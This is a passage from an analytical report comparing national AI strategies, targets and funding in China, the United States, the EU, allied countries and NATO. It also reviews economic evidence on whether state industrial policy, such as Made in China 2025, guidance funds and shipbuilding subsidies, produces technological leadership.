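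Provincial figures also cast doubt on the national ones. Zhejiang, where Alibaba has its headquarters, reported about 680 billion yuan of core AI revenue for 2025, with growth of at least 20%, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026). If the figures were comparable, Zhejiang would account for 57% of the national total, and revenue in the rest of China, including Beijing and Shenzhen, would have had to grow by nearly 80% in a year to produce the national growth rate. Zhejiang and the ministry probably count different firms.

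The latest official figure may not be new either. In December 2026 Wei Wei, who directs MIIT's science and technology department, again put the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,600 firms, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Another year of 40% growth would have brought the industry to nearly 1.7 trillion yuan, so he was probably repeating the estimate for 2025.

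The technology goal for 2025 was easy to meet because it required only "some" Chinese technologies to lead the world. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models is probably enough to meet it. The State Council also wanted AI to become the main driving force of industrial upgrading by 2025, but no published evidence indicates that it did.

China has made the least progress on a weakness that the State Council itself identified in 2017, when it listed high-end chips and core algorithms among the areas where China lacked major original results. Nine years later, Wei was still promising breakthroughs in both. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. American export controls, which began after the 2017 plan, have made those breakthroughs both harder to achieve and more urgent.

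The State Council also didn't foresee which technology would matter most. Its goals for 2025 and 2030 name brain-inspired, swarm and hybrid intelligence, but not the large language models that private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI later built. A long-term plan can keep money and students flowing into a field even when it is wrong about the details.

### AI Plus and its adoption targets

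In August 2025 the State Council (2025) turned its attention to the use of AI with its AI Plus initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The main target is for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China is to become a "smart society" by 2035.

The State Council did not define this rate, which could be the share of people who own such a device, the share of devices in use or the share of new devices sold. Xinhua reports that manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would need about five years to ship enough for 70% of China's population. But they could reach a 70% share of sales in a year or two by adding AI features to most new models. In Chongqing,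 a large centre of computer manufacturing, AI computers made up 19.4% of output in the baseline for its new plan.

MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued jointly with seven other government bodies, sets targets that are easier to count. By 2027 China is to have 1,000 industrial AI agents, 500 typical uses for others to copy, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 1,000 model enterprises. Local governments are to give firms vouchers for computing and model access. Chu (2026) reports in *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* that in August 2026 the ministry added a target for the end of 2027, a national pool of 3,000 companies that install AI for others.

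The service-provider target addresses a bottleneck, since lack of expertise is the reason European firms most often give for not using AI after considering it. The other numbers measure progress less well. Officials can meet the 1,000-agent target by approving agents that few factories use. The share of major manufacturers using AI is a better measure, but Wei's figure of over 30% is the same as the one for June 2026, so it does not show how much adoption rose in the second half of the year.

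China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that Yang Chao, of a research centre under China's State Council, said the main obstacles in manufacturing were cost, the variety of production settings, and strict requirements for data and reliability, rather than the limitations of large models. A national target does little about these obstacles unless it comes with funding for the slow work of adapting AI to each factory.

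### The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. His comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views. The greater emphasis has not produced firm targets for AI. None of the 20 main indicators in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is specifically about AI.

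The plan separates "binding" indicators, which officials must meet, from "anticipatory" ones, which express an expectation. The binding indicators include air quality, carbon emissions, grain and years of schooling. All three innovation indicators are anticipatory.

| Indicator | Target for 2025 | Latest result | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in research and development spending | Over 7% | 9.1% | Over 7% |
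| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 12 | 16 | Over 22 |
| Core digital industries' share of the economy | 10% | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% |

The older targets and the results come from China Briefing. China beat all three targets, but official pressure can easily raise patent counts, and the digital industries include telecommunications and electronics as well as AI.

The plan gives more detail on methods. The government is to buy and lease computing services, build datasets for sectors such as energy and health care, and study the construction of very large computing clusters. It will also "explore" paths to general AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the financing is as important as the rhetoric. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some large banks were aiming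 to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Those loans go to all kinds of technology, and nobody has published how much reaches AI.

Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, finds the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". He cites a proposal to share data from state research projects with companies, which does not specify who would receive the data or how much.

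### Pilot bases and provincial plans

China is setting up national pilot bases to help AI applications move from working prototype to routine use. Each base brings together computing power, models and data, opens real production settings for tests, and tries to turn successful solutions into standards. This could help small manufacturers that can't afford to experiment alone. There are more than 30 bases, but the count is a poor measure of how far along each one is. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is still building a base for industrial software, with 20 demonstration uses planned, according to Xinhua.

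The base for mobile devices in Dongguan was also at an early stage when it published *国家人工智能应用中试基地（移动终端方向）2026年“揭榜挂帅”项目公告* (2026), a call for partners on 26 projects. These include AI phones, drones, circuit-board design and supply-chain scheduling. The base invited only expressions of interest and warned applicants that the call would not lead directly to contracts. The National Energy Administration has a similar scheme for the energy sector. Its *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026) lists 51 uses of AI, such as planning power grids, and the agency invites energy companies to team up with AI developers and apply for pilot status.

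All 31 mainland provinces have included AI in their own five-year plans. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts 27 that plan high-quality datasets, 23 that want to expand or improve computing infrastructure and 17 that emphasise models and algorithms. Some have found a local niche, such as Ningxia, which plans datasets for its wine industry. But if most provinces pursue the same priorities, many will build things nobody needs, and an official at the national planning agency warned them against "blind expansion".

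Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that Chinese local governments had raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without regard for power supply or demand. China is short of chips, and its planning system encouraged local governments to waste them by scattering them among half-used data centres. The new plan gives the central government more control over where data centres are built.

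Chongqing's targets show how national goals reach the provincial level. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission published a consultation draft of its *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划* (Chongqing "AI+" Development Plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan period) and has since issued the final version.

| Indicator in the Chongqing draft | 2025 | 2030 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | 21.1 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan | No |
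| AI companies | 89 | 200 | No |
| High-quality datasets | 340 | 5,000 | No |
| Computing power for AI (petaflops) | 24,000 | 110,000 | No |
| Penetration of smart devices and agents | Not given | 90% | No |
| Domestic replacement of core AI hardware and software | Not given | At least 60% | Yes |

Chongqing copied the State Council's 90% target without adding a baseline. Only three of the draft's 16 indicators are binding: one for domestic replacement and two that limit unlawful content in training data and models' answers. If the final plan keeps this division, local officials will be held more strictly accountable for self-reliance and content control than for whether AI makes local firms more productive.

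### American continuity and reversals

American leadership in AI has been an explicit federal goal since February 2019, when President Trump ordered agencies to give AI research priority. Congress gave the effort a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021 and stayed in force after President Biden took office that month. Biden kept the goal, signed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to subsidise chip factories, and introduced broad export controls on AI chips.

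Biden and Trump differed most over safety and regulation. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of advanced models to report to the government and called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and told agencies to undo actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. In July his administration published America's AI Action Plan, which covers innovation, infrastructure and international policy, along with three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement.

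Some of Trump's reversals of Biden's AI policy changed less than they seemed to. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on clean energy and labour standards. Trump revoked that order in July, but the order that replaced it also opened federal land to data centres. Chorzempa finds clear similarities between the American action plan and China's five-year plan, since both treat AI as central to strategic competition and favour faster development, wide use and open models. The largest difference he sees is that Washington mainly wants to remove barriers, while Beijing gives the state a much more active role.

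American policy is fragile because much of it depends on presidential orders. Stanford HAI counted 58 federal regulations related to AI in 2025, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of them. A later president can revoke such orders in a day, and the orders can't settle disputes that need a law. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and tied some federal funds to states' cooperation. Companies still face different rules in different states, and they don't know which rules will survive.

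### Federal research money

Federal spending on AI has grown quickly from a low base. Stanford HAI estimates that it totaled $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, including $15.9 billion in grants. The 2024 total was about $5.9 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation (NSF) each provided roughly 40% of that year's grants, while the Department of Defense accounted for almost three quarters of the contracts and similar agreements. The estimate relies on public award records, so it leaves out classified contracts and work that agencies do in their own laboratories.

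This is far below what the government's advisers wanted. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The two figures don't cover exactly the same spending, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

Congress first authorises spending and then decides separately how much to provide. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $15.6 billion for the NSF in 2024, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut. This uncertainty makes it very hard for universities to plan ten-year research programmes.

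In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Stanford HAI notes that the mission's ambition has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project. But an executive order can only redirect money that Congress has already provided, so the mission's scale will depend on later budgets.

### Plans in the EU

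The EU's first coordinated AI plan, in 2018, aimed for public and private investment of more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the EU's investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. It also found that the Commission and national governments had not coordinated well.

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers computing, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules. It builds on InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Three quarters of the €200 billion is supposed to come from private investors. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025 to speed up adoption in industry and government, with about €1 billion, mostly from existing EU programmes.

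€1 billion across the whole EU is very little money for its adoption goal. By 2030 the EU wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, data analysis or AI, and the Commission tracks each of the three separately. In 2025, 20% of firms used AI. Reaching 75% would take an average rise of 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 points in 2025, some of which came from a change in the survey. AI use in Denmark and Finland has recently risen faster than that, so the goal isn't absurd, but Romania and Poland would need changes that this budget can't pay for.

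The timetable for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has changed more than the goals. The law entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A delay gives companies time to wait for unfinished technical standards, but it penalises those that prepared early and makes the next deadline less credible.

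### Plans in Britain, France, Germany and Canada

National governments control most of the money and nearly all the schools, universities and procurement that could spread AI. Four of the largest allied economies began their national AI strategies early.

| Country | First major plan | Initial funding | Recent goal or commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017 | C$125 million | C$2 billion for computing, announced in 2024 |
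| Britain | 2018 | Nearly £1 billion, including private money | Twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 |
| France | 2018 | €1.5 billion | €109 billion of investment pledges, announced in 2025 |
| Germany | 2018 | €3 billion, later raised to €5 billion | 10% of economic output based on AI by 2030 |

Canada was the first country with a national AI strategy. It put most of the money into research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, which became internationally important. The strategy did little to spread AI use among businesses, only 12.2% of which used AI in 2025, according to Statistics Canada. Canada also built just one notable model that year.

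A change of government set Britain's public computing plans back by about a year. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Five months later it accepted an action plan that called for a large expansion of public computing, and in June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million, roughly restoring the original goal.

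The French and German commitments are difficult to check. Most of the €109 billion pledged in France would pay for data centres and come from private and foreign investors, so the spending depends on those investors' later decisions. Germany's 10% goal needs a rule for deciding which output is "based on AI", because without one a carmaker that uses AI to inspect paint could count all of its output or almost none.

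### What NATO can decide

NATO members adopt common strategies by consensus, agree technical standards so that their forces can work together, and jointly fund the alliance's headquarters and networks. This common funding amounts to only about 0.3% of the allies' total defence spending, including America's. National governments decide nearly everything else. NATO has no power to regulate commercial AI, set research budgets or tell a government which systems to buy, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

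Defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. It commits members to six principles for military AI, including lawfulness, reliability and human responsibility. The 2024 revision kept the principles, added concerns about generative AI and disinformation, and called for a shared network to test military AI. These goals are general enough that a member could meet them without fielding any new systems.

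DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator, sets problems, such as communicating while an enemy jams the signal, and gives selected companies grants, advice and access to test centres. It chose 150 companies for its 2026 programme. Each initially receives €100,000, which can help a start-up test a sensor, but the total of €15 million is far less than a frontier model costs. The separate NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from 24 allies to invest in young companies. The United States does not take part.

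Many start-ups find it harder to sell to an army than to build a prototype. In June 2025 NATO leaders therefore endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members should generally bring new technologies into service within 24 months. NATO's own purchases suggest this is possible. In 2025 it bought an AI system from the American company Palantir about six months after defining what it needed. The system, a version of Maven, helps commanders analyse battlefield information. NATO could act quickly because it was buying for its own command. For national forces, meeting the 24-month limit depends on 32 governments changing their procurement rules, and NATO can't penalise those that don't.

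### Public and private investment compared

The most common comparison of AI funding uses private investment, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The ratio is 23 to 1, or about 15 to 1 after adjusting for the size of the two economies. American private investors put about 14 times as much into AI that year as the federal government had awarded in the previous 12 years.

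These figures leave out Chinese state money. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (ciw.news, 2026) cites an estimate that government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and concludes that total funding is considerably closer than the private figures suggest. But that is an average of less than $8 billion a year over 24 years. Adding that to China's private total would still leave the United States ahead by 14 to 1. Even if the funds had spent it all in ten years, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

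Private investment in China may also be higher than $12.4 billion. A count of Chinese deals gives $37 billion for the first half of 2026 and implies about $20 billion for all of 2025, so a ratio based on 2025 may already be out of date. The same money also buys more in China, where engineers and construction cost less.

Other omissions make the American lead in dollars look smaller. The private totals mainly count investors' purchases of stakes in AI companies, so they leave out what large technology companies invest in their own businesses. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together had capital spending of about $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, had announced spending of 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years.

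The American total also includes foreign money, because it counts investment by the location of the company that receives it. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, equal to 14% of the year's total.

European public spending is particularly hard to compare. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 in the European countries it tracks, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. American federal contracts came to $3.9 billion. Many of the European figures are the maximum value of an agreement, which a government may never spend, while the American figures are actual commitments. The European total also leaves out grants, which make up most American public funding. France's first AI plan alone promised several times the amount recorded in its contracts, so the total misses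 most European support.

Counts of state-backed supercomputers for AI avoid some of these accounting problems. By 2025 China had 85 that were public or shared with private companies, North America had 41, and Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from three in 2018. European governments have therefore kept at least one of their promises. The counts don't reflect the size of the machines, though, and private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters.

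### How sustained the strategies have been

China's strategy has been the most sustained of the three. The central government has kept its main goals for nine years, included them in two five-year plans and extended them to every province. It has met the numerical targets that outsiders can check, although several were loosely defined or easy to inflate. Its record is weakest on chips, where success depends more on engineering and foreign equipment than on government effort.

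The United States has consistently sought AI leadership and supported chip production, but its positions on regulation, research budgets and exports have shifted. It has set few numerical targets for AI, which makes it hard to hold the government to account. Private investment has so far made up for these gaps many times over, but investors can withdraw much faster than a government can. If returns disappoint, spending on data centres could fall within a year, and the federal research budget is far too small to replace it.

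Among the allies, the EU has kept similar aims since 2018 but fell short of its early investment ambitions and is well behind on adoption. Britain paused and restarted its computing plans, while Canada funded research steadily for years before giving computing and business use similar attention. NATO's strategy has been stable since 2021, but this has little effect because the alliance controls so little money.

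The United States has the best models and by far the most investment, despite having the least consistent state strategy. This suggests that a country does not need a sustained plan to reach the frontier. It is weaker evidence that a country can stay there without one, because American laboratories have so far had abundant private capital.

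## Studies of whether state support produces leadership

China has had the most sustained AI strategy, but its record alone can't show whether the strategy helped, because nobody knows how the country would have done without it. Economists have tried to answer this kind of question about industrial policy (government support for chosen industries), but mostly in manufacturing. The research is also thin for such a large subject. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of China's industrial policy as "still in its infancy".

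### Separating support from success

Governments often back firms that already look likely to succeed. If a ministry gives grants to the most inventive battery makers and they then grow quickly, the grants may have caused the growth or made no difference. Officials also sometimes prop up weak firms to save jobs, which makes useful support look harmful. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) adds that governments use several tools at once. An electric-car maker might get cheap land, a tax exemption and a government order in the same year, and its sales figures won't show which of them mattered.

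The most common remedy is to compare supported firms with similar firms that received no support. If output per worker rises by 12% in the first group and 10% in the second, economists credit the policy with the difference of two percentage points. This works only if output per worker would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the policy, so researchers check whether the groups' trends matched before it began.

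When a government extends a policy to different products in different years, or a new law suddenly limits what officials can do, researchers can compare the products or cities affected early with those affected later or not at all.

To build a structural model, economists write equations for how firms decide to enter an industry, invest and produce. They fit the equations to real data and then run the model without the subsidies. This method can estimate the subsidies' effects on a whole industry, including foreign competitors, but the estimates are reliable only if the equations describe firms' decisions well.

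### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including information technology, robotics and electric cars. It never published a list of the firms it supported, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of listed manufacturers for mentions of the plan (*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, 2022). They compared 718 firms that mentioned it with 939 that did not, using data from 2011 to 2018.

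The plan seems to have raised innovation subsidies to the chosen firms by about 20%. Their research spending also rose by 0.45% of sales, a sizeable increase when the average firm spent 3.9%. But Branstetter and Li found no clear improvement in patents, profit margins or productivity. They estimated that total factor productivity rose by about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2% to 5%. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but a modest and still valuable one is possible. Adding data up to 2021 did not change the main results.

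SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, notes that the chosen firms were already larger and more research-intensive before the plan. Because of this selection, a simple comparison with other firms after 2015 would have made the policy look like a success.

The chosen firms also received no more subsidy in total than the others. Officials seem to have relabelled or redirected money that would have reached these firms anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that singling out firms for this plan achieved little, but much weaker evidence about whether Chinese subsidies work, since the comparison firms received them too.

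Smaller technology firms responded differently. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that bank lending to these firms rose in the targeted industries. Firms whose mix of capital and labour suited their region normally applied for more patents than other firms, but in the targeted industries this advantage disappeared for about two years after 2015. Easier credit may have helped firms expand in regions that didn't suit them.

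The best evidence in favour of Chinese technology policy covers a longer period. In 1999 the government published a list of priority high-tech products, which it revised four times up to 2011. Wu (2025), in *International Spillovers of China’s High-Tech Industrial Policies*, compared 368 listed products with unlisted ones in the same industries. Five years after a product was listed, its exports were 42% higher than they would have been otherwise. Comparing products within industries reduces the risk that this result reflects the government listing products whose exports were about to grow anyway.

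Wu also found that China imported 57% more of the targeted capital equipment from Germany after five years. Chinese factories were selling more advanced goods but still buying many of their machines from abroad. This route to leadership depends on foreign suppliers, and they are no longer willing to sell China the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

### Shipbuilding

China made less than 10% of the world's ships in 2000 and became the largest producer within about a decade. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) uses a structural model and data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate how much of this growth was due to state support. Nobody publishes the full subsidy amounts, so the paper infers them from how far Chinese shipyards' costs fell after the policies began.

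They put the total at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). Of this, 431 billion yuan helped new shipyards to open, for example through cheap land, while 156 billion supported production and 37 billion supported investment. Support between 2006 and 2013 made China the market leader, raising its share of the world market by more than 40%. China took 70% of this expansion from Japan and South Korea.

Over the long run, Chinese shipbuilders' profits rose by only 18 yuan for every 100 yuan of subsidy. Entry subsidies were the most wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. Production and investment subsidies were less wasteful because they favoured larger yards with lower costs. Spending more in downturns, when building is cheaper, would have been nearly twice as effective at raising the industry's profits.

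The government may have wanted something other than profit. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, while subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. Roughly calculated, the programme would break even for China if the benefit from the extra trade were about 6% of its value. A government might also reasonably accept a poor financial return to strengthen its navy. Production of military ships rose severalfold at yards that built commercial ones, though the data on this are limited.

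### Costs across the economy

State support can help an industry while drawing workers and capital away from the rest of the economy. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land cost China the equivalent of 4% of its economic output each year. The paper's model suggests that industrial policies lower the country's productivity by about 1.2% by directing resources to less productive uses.

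*Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* (Kaiji Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for one tool, cheap credit. In the paper's model, misallocation already lowers Chinese manufacturing productivity by 2.9%, and abolishing cheap credit would raise the loss to 5.5%. The loans mostly go to industries with high returns that banks and investors had underfunded. They also keep more unproductive "zombie" firms alive, but the gains outweigh this harm. Both results can be right, because a policy that would harm a well-functioning market can help one that already works badly.

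Reviews of the wider research are similarly mixed. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, 2024) argues that newer studies, which address the selection problem more carefully, are more favourable to industrial policy than older ones. *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific* (Arias, 2026), another IMF paper, finds only small and short-lived links between such policies and firms' performance across the region. How a government gives support seems to matter more than how much it gives. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) found that direct subsidies to listed Chinese firms grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018 and tended to go to the less productive firms. But *Gains from Targeting?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) found that subsidies for buying advanced equipment raised investment and improved firms' performance.

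### Government guidance funds

This research comes closest to AI in its studies of guidance funds. A central or local government puts in money from taxes or land sales, state-owned companies and banks add more, and the fund buys stakes in young firms. Unlike a grant, a stake can make a profit when the fund sells it. Most of the money goes through other investment funds first, so officials often don't choose the firms themselves.

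The widely quoted totals of $912 billion for all these funds and $184 billion for AI firms come from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), who traced the investments of 1,863 funds. The 9,623 AI firms among the recipients received about $19 million each on average. The paper describes the $912 billion in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, some of which the funds may not have spent. It also counts a firm as AI if its registration mentioned terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", so much of the $184 billion probably went to firms that don't develop AI models.

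Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, report that the funds aimed to raise $1.52 trillion, but only 26% had reached their own target by 2021. Only about a third had made any investments, though the database may have missed some. Poorer regions lacked good start-ups and private partners, and new local leaders often lost interest in their predecessors' funds.

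Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms increased their software output by about 500% after receiving state investment, a faster rate than firms with private backing. But private investors had chosen firms that were already producing three times as much software, and a small firm can more easily grow by a large percentage. For example, a firm that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400% but adds 24 products rather than ten.

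State money may also attract private money. Of the AI firms that received both, 71% got government investment first. Private investors might have followed because officials had found good firms, or because the investors expected firms with official backing to win government contracts. Beraja and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown the resulting innovation was worth the cost.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to isolating the funds' effect. A 2014 law made it harder for Chinese cities to give subsidies, and the cities that had subsidised most heavily turned to venture investment instead. They then had fewer new firms than other cities, but those firms were better capitalised, and the cities gained more patents and more private venture investment. This suggests that buying stakes works better than handing out subsidies, but not necessarily better than doing nothing, because some of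 the improvement may have come from ending bad subsidies.

China's most capable fund managers seem to avoid state money. In an experiment, researchers asked Chinese fund managers to choose between potential investors. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid government money, and that the best performers disliked it most. The published study, *Investing with the Government* (2023), identifies political interference as the main reason. This is a serious problem because the state supplies over 80% of the money for stakes in unlisted Chinese companies, according to Caixin Weekly's *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (2025).

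Many local governments also chose the same industries. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies* summarises a study of 3.3 million policy documents, which found that firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copied other cities' policies. In January 2026 the central government issued its first national rules for government investment funds, partly to stop this duplication, as Zhu (2026) reports in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*.

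### American public research

American governments have mostly supported research rather than chosen companies, and studies of this support are more favourable. One of the best that Cheng and colleagues cite is Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), which examines small research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials had ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare firms just above the cut-off with similar ones just below it. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Larger grants at a later stage had little effect.

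Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied military research in several rich countries because defence budgets rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. Public research money therefore seems, on average, to add to private research rather than replace it.

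Neither study is about AI, where the link to public research is historical. From the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early AI work at American universities, and public grants trained many of the people who later worked in company laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic built their models with private capital that universities could not match. The strongest objection to calling this a private success is that the companies relied on decades of research they had not paid for. The state's role is also growing again. *The Big AI State* (Brian Chen, 2026) argues that the Trump administration is pursuing massive government projects in AI while removing regulations.

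Public research can succeed without producing a national champion, as it did in Canada. From 2004 a publicly funded research programme supported Geoffrey Hinton and others working on neural networks, which few people then thought promising. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field turned to neural networks. Google bought the group's start-up the following year. American companies had the money and computing power to exploit Canada's research lead.

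### Electric vehicles, solar panels and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Electric vehicles are the best recent evidence that a sustained state strategy can produce leadership. China began large trials in 2009, and CSIS estimated that state support for the industry totalled about $231 billion by the end of 2023. Buyers received subsidies, cities bought electric buses and taxis, and carmakers had to meet quotas. By 2024, nearly half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. Wei and colleagues report that CATL, now the world's largest battery maker, was among the firms that received guidance fund money.

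The later subsidies seem to have been worth their cost. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) simulates the market without the subsidies of 2024, which averaged 17,813 yuan per vehicle. It estimates that each yuan of subsidy produced 3.38 yuan of total benefit to buyers and producers. That result is for a mature market, so it can't show whether the riskier early spending was worthwhile. The industry also has too many carmakers, and price wars have left several with heavy losses.

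Solar panels are an even clearer case of a follower overtaking the inventor. Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. From 2000, Germany created much of the early mass market by guaranteeing high prices for solar power, which German consumers paid for. But Chinese manufacturers, with cheap loans and land, met much of that demand and expanded faster than anyone else. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel manufacturing, so creating early demand, as Germany did, doesn't necessarily build an industry at home.

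Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also had sustained state support, but it failed. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build an intelligent computer that would reason by following logical rules and use many processors at once. The project cost about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, over ten years. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few companies wanted the specialized ones. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

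The same ministry had done much better a few years earlier with a joint project that helped Japanese companies catch up in memory chips. Everybody knew what a better chip was, and the companies could follow the leader's direction. In the Fifth Generation project, officials had to guess which kind of AI would work. A longer or better-funded project would probably have cost more without correcting the mistake.

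### What states can build

States seem fairly good at building things that many companies need but that take longer to pay off than private investors will wait. China expanded its universities for decades and now educates about half of the researchers at a leading AI conference. It also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it has built shipyards, solar factories and battery plants on a huge scale. Governments can also be the first customers of young industries, as the police were for Chinese facial-recognition firms.

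The strongest objection is that much of this might have happened without state support. China had high savings, a huge home market and, for many years, cheap labour. Foreign companies brought in factories and expertise, and Wu found that the export gains from listing a product were particularly large among foreign-owned firms and joint ventures. The shipbuilding model is the best answer to this objection because it estimates what would have happened without support, and the estimated gain in market share from support is still large. No comparable estimate exists for universities or electricity.

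States have found it harder to create frontier laboratories. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder used its profits to pay for chips and researchers. Moonshot AI raised most of its money from venture capital firms and technology companies, including Alibaba. Neither was an obvious choice for officials when it began in 2023. Both cases fit the evidence that guidance funds pick firms with weaker records and that the best investors avoid state money.

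The state has still helped these privately funded laboratories. Chinese public universities educated most of DeepSeek's staff, and both companies benefit from national investment in electricity and networks. Z.ai has taken money from several city governments and has also built strong models. China seems not to have needed state investors to create its best laboratories, but that doesn't mean such investors can't help.

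Of the technologies where state support has had disappointing results, advanced chips have cost the most. China's national chip fund has raised nearly 700 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014, yet Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. In Wuhan, local officials backed founders with little industry experience to build a chip factory with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan, and the project failed before it produced anything.

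Taiwan is the strongest counterexample. Its government supplied almost half of TSMC's initial capital in 1987, after private investors showed little interest, and had already paid for the research institute that trained many of the company's first engineers. A state can therefore help build the world's best chipmaker. But Taiwan could buy foreign equipment and sell to American customers, while export controls prevent China from doing much of either. China's record is partly a result of those controls, and might be much better if ASML could sell its machines there without restriction.

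### Strategy against a research lead

Sustained state support helped China overtake countries that had started ahead in ships, solar panels and electric cars. But the basic products changed slowly enough for a follower to learn how to make them. Chinese firms could also buy foreign machines, and a large, cheap supply was enough to win customers. A country five years behind in solar cells could still sell panels, whereas AI users can switch to a better model in a day.

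The claim that strategy outweighs a research lead is therefore well supported for robot and vehicle manufacturing, and probably for electricity and skills. It has little support for frontier model development, where the right direction is uncertain and a plan can lock in a mistake. Advanced chips are in between because the target is fairly clear, as it was for Japanese memory chips, but China can't buy the machines it would need to catch up quickly.

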